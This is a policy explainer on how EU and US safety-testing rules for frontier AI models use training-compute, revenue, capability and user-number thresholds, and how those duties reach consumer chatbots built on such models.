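# Do testing duties for frontier AI models reach consumer chatbots? How the thresholds are set and what they cover

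## Models, chatbots and the kinds of testing duty

Governments in Europe and the United States now require or request safety testing of the most capable artificial intelligence. Their rules mostly refer to *models*. A model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that a developer adjusts during training until the network can write text, produce code or describe a picture. Most people use models only through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, a product that a company builds around one or more models and can change without changing the models themselves. A rule about testing models may therefore apply to a particular chatbot fully, partly or not at all, depending on which part of the product the rule covers, who has to do the testing, and where the chatbot's model came from.

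### From model to chatbot

A model takes in text and returns text. To turn it into a chatbot, someone has to add an interface, standing instructions about how to behave, filters that block some requests, and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. The model together with that software is an AI system. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction. According to the explanatory passage in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and become systems when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents also counts an interface as a system component, so adding just a text box to a model is probably enough to make it a system.

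A consumer chatbot is an AI system that a company offers to the general public for open-ended conversation. Some are companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user and meet social or emotional needs.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the Act's terms for these models, systems and companies. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. A general-purpose AI system runs on such a model and can itself serve many purposes, which describes most consumer chatbots. The provider is whoever develops the model or system, or has it developed, and brings it to market under its own name, whether or not it charges money. A downstream provider, in ordinary use, is a company that builds its system on someone else's model, though the Act's definition also covers a company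 that builds on its own model.

Lawmakers can attach a duty to any of these links because different companies often control them, and each company can see and fix different things. The developer chooses the training data and can check the model for dangerous knowledge before anyone builds a product with it. Only the product's maker knows what persona it has written, what it does about children, or how the product's memory works. Some lawmakers have gone further up the chain than the model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's S.B. 1047 would have put obligations on the operators of computing clusters as well as on developers and auditors. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

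Sexton (2026) points out in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that attaching duties to the model leaves a gap. Products that let a model operate a computer, such as OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, are systems with risks of their own, and he thinks rules on models will not cover them. The EU deals with part of this problem. When a company builds its own model into its own product, the recital keeps the duties for the model in force alongside any duties for the system. The European Commission also counts integration into an application as one way of placing a model on the market, so a developer cannot escape the model rules by selling only a finished chatbot.

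The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that governance texts define "AI system" much more fully than "AI model", which they often describe only by reference to systems. This matters mainly when a law gives model makers and system makers different duties, because someone then has to decide where the model ends and the system begins.

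### One chatbot, several models

A single chatbot may run on several models, as ChatGPT did in late November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the Free and Go plans received GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Paying subscribers who chose GPT-6 received GPT-6 Sol, or the newer GPT-6.2 once the update reached them. The "Pro" setting, which was not included in the Plus plan (about $20), ran on GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT automatically switched subscribers on the $200 plan to an older model when they used up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance.

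A chatbot may also use a router, software that picks a model for each request. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* described an "Auto Router" that an administrator could set to send harder questions to a lighter model, Thinking mini. OpenAI later cut back on this switching, though its older models may still route some requests for safety reasons.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automated checks run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When a check flags a risky request about hacking, the software reruns the request on a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and labels the reply with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. A web page or file that Claude reads can also trigger the check, even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Two people using the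 same chatbot, or one person sending two messages, can therefore be talking to models with different testing histories.

One model may also serve thousands of products. GPT-5.6 Luna answers free users of ChatGPT, and OpenAI also sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its replies. Each customer writes its own instructions and builds its own product. Some of the developer's safeguards work differently in these products. Anthropic's automatic switching, for example, is on by default in its own apps, but API customers have to set it up, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

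### Training compute and FLOP

Laws that apply to models most often use training compute to define which ones they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform in training a model. Sexton compares it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, a whole number of fixed length scaled by an exponent. Multiplying two such numbers is one operation. The similar abbreviation FLOPS stands for floating-point operations *per second* and measures a machine's speed. CSIS mistakenly explains the legal thresholds in operations per second, but the laws set them as a total number of operations.

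The European Commission associates 10^23 FLOP, a one followed by 23 zeros, with training a model of about a billion parameters on a large dataset. The thresholds that matter most for testing are higher, at 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the American state laws. A single chip running continuously at a million billion operations per second would need about three years to reach 10^23, about 317 years to reach 10^25, and more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips working together would reach 10^25 in under twelve days and 10^26 in about four months.

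Training compute measures the computation used to train a model, so the figure stays the same however many people use the model. A start-up that builds on another developer's model takes on that model's figure, even though it had no part in the training.

### Five things people call a testing obligation

"Testing obligation" is a loose phrase, and at least five different arrangements go by it:

- The developer must test. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models) must evaluate it, which includes adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.
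- The developer must publish how it tests. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.
- An outside auditor must check. Illinois S.B. 315 makes third-party evaluation compulsory.
- A government body may test. In the United States this is the work of a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, long known as CAISI, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
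- The developer may offer access voluntarily. President Donald Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) provides for a framework under which companies can show new models to the government before release.

Lawmakers, researchers and companies disagree over whether outside evaluation should be compulsory and who should do it. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, CSIS reports, leaving only a duty to disclose whether any had taken place. Both versions could loosely be called "AI safety testing bills", but only the July version would have required someone independent to examine a model. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who helped to draft the EU's code of practice for model developers, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry objected that the code's provisions on outside evaluation went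 beyond the EU's AI Act. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, contends in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that private evaluators lack the capacity and the security clearances to stand in for government reviewers.

Voluntary access can lead to serious testing, but it lasts only while everyone involved agrees to it. Britain's AI Security Institute examines new models before release when developers let it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, and withdrew that request in October 2026. Outsiders may also struggle to learn what a voluntary scheme involves. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published the text by September,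 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

None of the five kinds of duty requires a government to examine a model and decide whether the company may release it, roughly as regulators do with new medicines. A general duty to get such approval would be stricter, and is rare. CSIS identifies four measures that recur across the nine frameworks it compared: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Government approval is not among them. In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but the developer carries out or commissions the evaluation itself.

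In the spring of 2026, the White House briefly explored government review of AI models before release, after Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes section 3(c) of the order that Trump signed in June, which rules out reading the scheme as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

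Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on November 10 that would create such a gate. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, and the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help people carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. In mid-November the bill was still with House committees. Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was also unfinished at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a redraft that would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement,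 the use of AI systems to build further models with little human involvement.

### Three example chatbots

Three invented products show how much turns on the link to which a duty attaches.

Chatbot A is a large developer's general-purpose chatbot and runs on that developer's largest model. The same company trains the model, writes the instructions, operates the filters and deals with the public. To keep the example simple, every user gets the same model.

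Chatbot B is a companion app from a start-up. When a user writes a message, the app sends it to A's model through a paid API and displays the reply. The start-up has given the model a name, a personality and a memory of the user's life. The start-up has no copy of the model and cannot inspect its parameters, but it controls nearly everything that makes the app feel like a companion.

Chatbot C is also a companion app, and its users might not notice much difference from B. Its maker downloaded a small open-weight model, one whose developer has released the trained parameters for anyone to use, and fine-tuned it by training it further on a modest set of example conversations to make it warmer and more affectionate. C runs on its maker's own servers, so the original developer cannot see the conversations or switch the model off. Any tests that developer ran were on the model before the fine-tuning.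 Under the Commission's guidelines, C's maker would become the provider of a model only if the extra training used more than a third of the original compute, which few fine-tuners approach.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | General chatbot | Companion app | Companion app |
| Model | The developer's largest | The same model as A | A small open-weight model, fine-tuned |
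| Who trained the model | A's own developer | A's developer | Another developer, then C's maker |
| Who can change the model | A's developer | A's developer | C's maker |
| Who writes the persona and instructions | A's developer | The start-up | C's maker |

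## Setting a threshold by training compute and company size

Chatbots A and B run on a model that took far more computation to train than the one behind chatbot C. Governments that want to require safety testing only for the most capable models have to write a rule based on a difference like this. They choose what to measure and the value at which duties begin, decide whether to exempt small companies, and arrange for someone to revise the value as the technology changes. The EU and several American states all chose to measure training compute. The EU's threshold differs from the states' by a factor of ten, and both seem to be based more on which models existed at the time than on any measured danger.

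### Why lawmakers count computation

Much of the case for using training compute is that a developer can calculate it from its plans, before training the model. A regulator may want to hear about a model before the public can use it, or even before it exists. Tests of what a model can do require a trained model, and a product has no users to count until it launches.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's science service, give the usual formula:

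C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses each time it processes a token (a word or a piece of one), and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 3.6 x 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below the American one, and the developer could know this before training starts. The formula is crude but good enough for this purpose, since its estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came within about 6% of a much more careful calculation.

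Outsiders can also check the estimate of training compute, at least roughly, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of that speed they actually achieved. The result is usually within a factor of two of the first estimate. A cloud company that rents out the chips already has most of these figures and doesn't need to see the training data.

A compute threshold makes sense only if training compute is related to what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest early defence of the approach, relies on scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as developers use more computation to train it. Models that predict text better also tend to be more capable, so a developer who used less compute to stay under a threshold would usually end up with a worse model. Because computation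 costs money, a high threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford to comply.

Compute predicts a model's general ability much better than its performance on individual tasks, for which Erben and colleagues found it a poor predictor. This makes it an awkward measure for safety rules, which tend to focus on particular tasks such as breaking into computers or designing a pathogen. Two models trained with the same compute could differ a great deal in their ability to do either.

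Heim and Koessler had already accepted most of this. They called compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification, evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results would determine what safeguards it needed. They compared this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and carries out a thorough assessment only if it does. Some criticism of compute thresholds is aimed at more ambitious uses than this.

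### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The American figure dates from October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they secured it and the results of their safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary did so.

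It was also a placeholder for models that did not exist yet. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's vetoed S.B. 1047 had already used the figure in 2024, and S.B. 53 used it again in 2025. New York adopted it in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. CSIS says most of the state bills use the order's figure as their reference point, and that Illinois S.B. 315 has a structure similar to California's and New York's.

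Nobody seems to have derived the 10^26 threshold from evidence about danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report that no finding in the machine learning literature shows that models above this figure are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of S.B. 1047 treated the figure as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the use of a proxy, since the law routinely relies on them, but argue that this one is getting worse.

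The EU's figure has a similar history. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues infer that the drafters likely picked 10^25 because the most advanced models of the time were trained with around that much compute, but they do not cite an official derivation.

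Heim and Koessler attribute the gap between the two thresholds to different aims. In 2024, the largest models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 therefore covered only models larger than any then available, whose abilities were still unknown, and risked missing dangerous models already in use. A threshold of 10^25 also covered the leading models of the day, so governments could check developers' claims that those models were safe. A lower threshold would have added a margin of safety but burdened many developers whose models turned out to be harmless.

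These descriptions are out of date because both thresholds stayed the same while the models grew. Developers have since passed 10^26, so the American threshold is no longer above the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its own threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### What the figure leaves out

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made the best-known early case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted". Heim and Koessler replied that she had neglected what compute is useful for, misdescribed the existing rules, and overlooked the limited role a threshold can play. Later evidence deserves more weight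 than either paper, because both were written before late 2024, when developers began to get large gains from methods other than bigger training runs.

#### Efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If a level of ability took 10^26 operations to reach in 2023 and efficiency tripled every year, the same ability would take 10^26 divided by 27, or about 3.7 x 10^24, three years later. If efficiency instead grew sixfold every year, it would take 10^26 divided by 216, or about 4.6 x 10^23. Both rates are assumptions. Erben and colleagues note that measuring the real rate for the largest models is prohibitively expensive, so nobody knows it with much confidence.

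At the slower rate, an ability that needed 10^26 operations would need fewer than the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a little over two years. At the faster rate this would take about fifteen months, and after three years the compute needed would be within a factor of five of 10^23, the figure the Commission associates with ordinary general-purpose models. The small open-weight model inside Chatbot C could then do things that only the largest models could do when these laws were being drafted, while remaining far below either threshold.

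How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to ensure that every model with a given dangerous ability is tested, it should be lowered, because it misses C's model. But regulators who want to learn about new abilities as they first appear don't need to test C's model, since they should already have seen its abilities in a larger one. Erben and colleagues favor this second aim and would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They add that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build more capable models, so the newest abilities have continued to appear in the largest training runs.

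A gap in this argument is that a regulator can know an ability exists without anyone having checked how a given product handles it. The regulator may have learned everything it wanted to know about a skill from a large model in 2024, while C's maker has tested nothing in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related concern when he vetoed S.B. 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered.

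Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to erode a threshold gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. But in the 2025 study, Heim and his co-authors wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

#### Distillation and reuse

Distillation can further reduce the compute needed, even without any general advance in technique. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways a developer can obtain a comparable model while staying below a threshold.

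A rule can try to count the missing computation. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, along with pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and fine-tuning. But if the developer uses someone else's large model through an API, that computation runs in another company's data centre. Erben and colleagues point out that a count based on the developer's own hardware will miss it.

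Fine-tuning raises a similar problem because it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for pre-training. A company can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially, as C's maker did, while barely increasing the model's total training compute.

#### Computation after pre-training

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the compute used in pre-training. Later stages usually took about 1% as much, and the highest known figure for large models was about 14%. Developers also repeat those stages so often that measuring each one would be tedious. Heim and Koessler thought later improvements might raise a model's capabilities by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but doubted that any would let a model skip several generations.

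OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The company had trained the model to reason at length before replying, using rewards for successful answers, and o1 outperformed its rivals in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates from 2025 that 10 to 20% of the training budget goes to these later stages of training. Erben and colleagues give a figure of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and recommend counting all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters. They say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

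Wider definitions of training compute raise other problems, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether the lost work counts. A model might keep learning after release, so that running it also trains it. A large model over the threshold might design a more efficient successor under it. Lawyers could settle each of these questions, but two states with the same 10^26 threshold might settle them differently, and a developer near the threshold would have good reason to prefer the smaller total.

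#### Computation when answering

A reasoning model also uses more computation each time it replies, which often improves its answers but does not count toward its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this extra computation could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it, which would threaten the whole approach of setting thresholds by training compute.

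OpenAI's smaller reasoning models are the best evidence that capable models can fall below a training-compute threshold in practice. o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think S.B. 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. Both longer thinking and special training contributed to these results, and a threshold designed around pre-training does not properly account for either.

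More thinking time helps a model only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that a model at GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times more computation to answer with, might be unable to use most of it. Models reach plateaus, and getting past them takes substantial research. The paper also explains that adding answering time to the legal count is difficult because the total would depend on how somebody uses the model. A chatbot maker might let one model think for ten seconds on a free plan and ten minutes on a paid one, and the law would have to specify whether those count as the same thing.

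Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training was ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue. Erben and colleagues agree that the link between pre-training and ability has weakened, but still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release. They would change their minds if developers stopped training new large models and only improved old ones with methods that need little compute. Compute thresholds would then no longer work, and lowering them would cover many more models without reliably capturing the best. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

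So training compute is still a reasonable way to identify the companies that train the largest new models. But being below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is harmless, and that limitation is what matters for someone using Chatbot C.

### How many models will cross the line

Efficiency gains let capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more models over it. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, projected about 30 models above 10^26 floating-point operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

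Epoch AI began with the largest training run it expected each year, based on investment, chip prices and the length of training. It then spread other models out below that one in roughly the pattern of earlier years. In the middle scenario, the computation in the largest run grows 4.6 times a year and the biggest cluster of chips costs about $200 billion by 2030. The other scenarios show how much depends on money:

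| Epoch AI's scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms | About 80 | 528 |

The count so far looks lower than the projection. CSIS, using Epoch AI's own tracker in May 2026, found three models above 10^26 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Three should be treated as a minimum, because the tracker can place a model only if the public knows about it and someone can estimate its compute, and many developers do not publish the figure. The low count therefore doesn't show that the projection has failed. The projection also covers only notable models and counts several versions built on one training run as a single model, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

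As more models cross the threshold, a regulator must either hire more staff or give each model less attention. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP by 2026, and doubt that the enforcement authority could evaluate that many thoroughly. Epoch AI similarly concluded in 2025 that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

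### Adding a company-size test

Lawmakers can cover fewer models by adding a cost threshold. Critics of S.B. 1047 objected that falling prices would eventually bring ordinary developers above 10^26 operations. In response, its sponsors amended the bill to cover only models whose computation also cost at least $100 million. If the price of computation halves, $100 million buys twice as much, so the amount of computation needed to trigger the law rises without another vote.

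An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had the same $100 million cost floor. It also covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation. CSIS connects this clause with the alarm over the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The clause would have only partly closed one of the gaps described above, because a small, powerful model built without distillation could still have fallen outside the act. Legislators removed both the cost floor and the distillation clause from the final text.

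California's S.B. 53 places its main duties on developers that had annual gross revenue of at least $500 million in the previous calendar year and whose models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York then adopted the same revenue criterion in the final RAISE Act.

| Rule | Training compute | Money test | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 | None | Revoked in 2025 |
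| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Over 10^25 | None | In force |
| California S.B. 1047 | Over 10^26 | Model costs at least $100 million in compute | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, earlier version | Over 10^26, with a separate tier for distilled models | $100 million in compute, or $5 million for distilled models | Replaced |
| California S.B. 53 | Over 10^26 | Developer's revenue of $500 million | Signed in September 2025 |
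| RAISE Act, final version | Over 10^26 | Developer's revenue of $500 million | Signed in December 2025, later amended |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | None | $5 million on the model and $100 million on all models in 12 months | Not close to approval in mid-2026 |

Revenue is easier to verify than the cost of a training run because accountants already record it, but it is less closely tied to the danger. A young company could raise billions from investors and train a model with well over 10^26 operations, yet have sold very little the year before. Under a revenue test, its model would be exempt from the main duties until the company's revenue passed the threshold.

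Michigan's bill addresses the worry that a cheap model can come from a developer that spends heavily. DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on R1, but the experiments that led up to it seem to have cost far more. The bill would cover such models by combining a low spending threshold for the model with a high one for the developer's spending over a whole year.

The size tests in these laws apply to the company that develops the model. The start-up behind Chatbot B may earn almost nothing, but the model it rents is not exempt, because the relevant revenue is that of A's developer. Sending messages to that model does not make the start-up a frontier developer. Chatbot C's model falls below the compute threshold, so it is outside these laws whatever its developer earns.

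#### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on the company itself. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test would cover a well-funded company with nothing to sell.

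They prefer to regulate the company partly because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to update the rules less often. Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the laboratory's safety systems. A developer could run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold, and get something as powerful as a large one. A rule about the company can cover all of these. American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies, because careless management can quickly make a sound financial product risky. Medicines are different, they argue, because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

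This seems right about the largest laboratories, and for A's developer it would bring o1-mini and similar models back into scope. But it would miss capable models from small companies. A team that spends $20 million on a distilled model falls well below both a $1 billion threshold and the 10^26 compute threshold, and efficiency gains let such teams build more capable models every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard the exemption of small companies as a benefit, since officials have limited technical expertise and start-ups have little money for compliance, but someone worried mainly about what a cheap model can do will regard it as the main defect.

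A law can combine the model-based and company-based approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider laws in which a model above some threshold triggers duties that cover the whole company. The California and New York laws already mix the approaches to some extent, since they use both the model's compute and the developer's revenue.

### Changing the number later

A regulator who wants to keep a compute threshold current has to decide whether the law is meant to follow the frontier or to guard against a fixed level of ability. Technical care in the updating process cannot settle that choice, and the two aims move the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose it was set at 10^25 in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, the threshold would have to rise 64-fold in three years, to 6.4 x 10^26, to stay level with them. If efficiency triples each year, the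 threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 x 10^23 over the same period to keep catching the same level of ability. These growth rates are again assumptions, but under them the two thresholds end up more than 1,700 times apart.

Heim and Koessler suggest raising a threshold if the models above it turn out to pose little risk, and perhaps keeping it low if society is slow to adapt to what models can do. Erben and colleagues add that regulators can evaluate only a limited number of models, which favours a higher threshold.

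Erben and colleagues also compare ways of updating the threshold. A formula could set it a fixed distance below the largest known training run, for example one order of magnitude, so that it would rise automatically. But developers could not plan around a moving threshold, and the leading laboratories could shift it by choosing what to disclose. Scheduled reviews are more predictable, but companies could time their training runs around them. A permanent expert body could respond faster, but a government would have to fund it. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by such a body, though elsewhere in the same study they recommend reviews twice a year. The largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, so each six-month review would have to allow for roughly a doubling.

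The EU has the quicker procedure on paper. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers granted by the European Parliament and the member states' Council, either of which can object. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, so the exact number matters somewhat less. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published the advice to raise the threshold to 10^26 in October 2025, in a collection of outside studies that do not represent the Commission's position. When CSIS compared the rules in mid-2026, the EU's threshold was still 10^25.

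California's S.B. 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including those of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due at the start of 2027. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so a new threshold needs a new law. Under an earlier draft, the attorney general would also have reported to the legislature, with a proposal, if smaller developers or those well behind the frontier seemed able to create substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that clause.

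## Setting a threshold by capability or number of users

Chatbot C's model would stay below every compute threshold even if the app gained twenty million users or the model became very good at breaking into computers. Lawmakers worried about either possibility can count users or test abilities directly. The EU can consider both when it designates individual models. The US federal government bases its voluntary scheme for reviewing new models on a test of hacking ability, and keeps the test and the pass mark secret.

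### Designation in the EU

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model as one with systemic risk through the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, or by deciding that a particular model, whatever its compute, has capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can make that decision on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement of the Act. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions in Article 51. The panel must give its facts and reasons, and the Commission then decides.

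Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider. They include the model's number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, and its training compute, which counts as evidence even when it is below the threshold. The Commission also considers the kinds of input and output the model handles and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. These evaluations cover how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

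The remaining two criteria concern users. One is the model's effect on the EU market through its reach. The Commission must presume this effect is high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure. The annex also gives no weights or formula for combining the criteria, so a developer can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies under them, although it can do so for the compute threshold.

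The provider of a designated model has the same extra duties as the provider of a model above the threshold, even if the model has an open-source licence. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation, but only after six months and with new, detailed reasons.

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model has crossed the 10^25 threshold can argue that the extra duties should not apply. It sends its arguments with the notification it owes the European Commission within two weeks. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Suppose A met the threshold on March 1, and its developer notified the Commission on March 14 and received a rejection on June 15. The developer would have owed the extra duties since March 1, so it would have been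 a mistake to wait for the answer before testing.

Under the Commission's guidance, a provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk "for other reasons". The Commission explains only the first argument further, so a developer with a powerful model would be unwise to rely on having few customers.

Rebuttal probably matters more now than when the Act was drafted. A model trained with 2 x 10^25 operations was near the frontier in 2024 but is well behind it in 2026, so it should now be easier to show that such a model does not match the best ones.

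### Could popularity alone bring a model into scope?

There is a decent textual case that the number of users could be enough, since Article 51 refers to capabilities *or* impact. 10,000 business users is also not many for a model sold worldwide through an API. The number of users also affects how much harm a model can do. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, an app with 20,000 conversations a day will give that advice about once every 50 days, while a chatbot with 50 million will give it 50 times a day on average.

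The Act's definition of systemic risk, however, covers risks *specific to* the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and mentions reach as one reason such risks could significantly affect the EU market. On that reading, a large audience makes a highly capable model more worrying but cannot turn a mediocre model into a systemic risk. The presumption about 10,000 business users also applies to only one of several criteria. The Joint Research Centre's October 2025 collection includes an outside study of reach as a criterion for systemic risk, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

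Popularity alone probably would not be enough to trigger testing duties, but it could be the deciding factor for a model somewhat below the frontier. A free chatbot running on a developer's cheaper model might be such a case, since the cheaper model often serves the most people.

Counting users is also difficult. The start-up behind Chatbot B is one business customer of A's developer, no matter how many people talk to its companion. Those people register with the start-up, and Annex XIII does not specify whether they count as end users of the underlying model. With Chatbot C, there may be no registered users to count, because a company can download an open-weight model without registering.

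Even if the designation succeeded, the extra duties would fall on the original developer of the open-weight model, not on C's maker, which did too little fine-tuning to become a model provider. A rule aimed at popular chatbots would work better if it applied to the service, as the EU's user-number thresholds for large online platforms do.

### The American test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, doesn't mention training compute, revenue or users. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up the following process:

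1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
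3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The order rules out a mandatory licence and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a user of Chatbot A could not sue to have its model tested.

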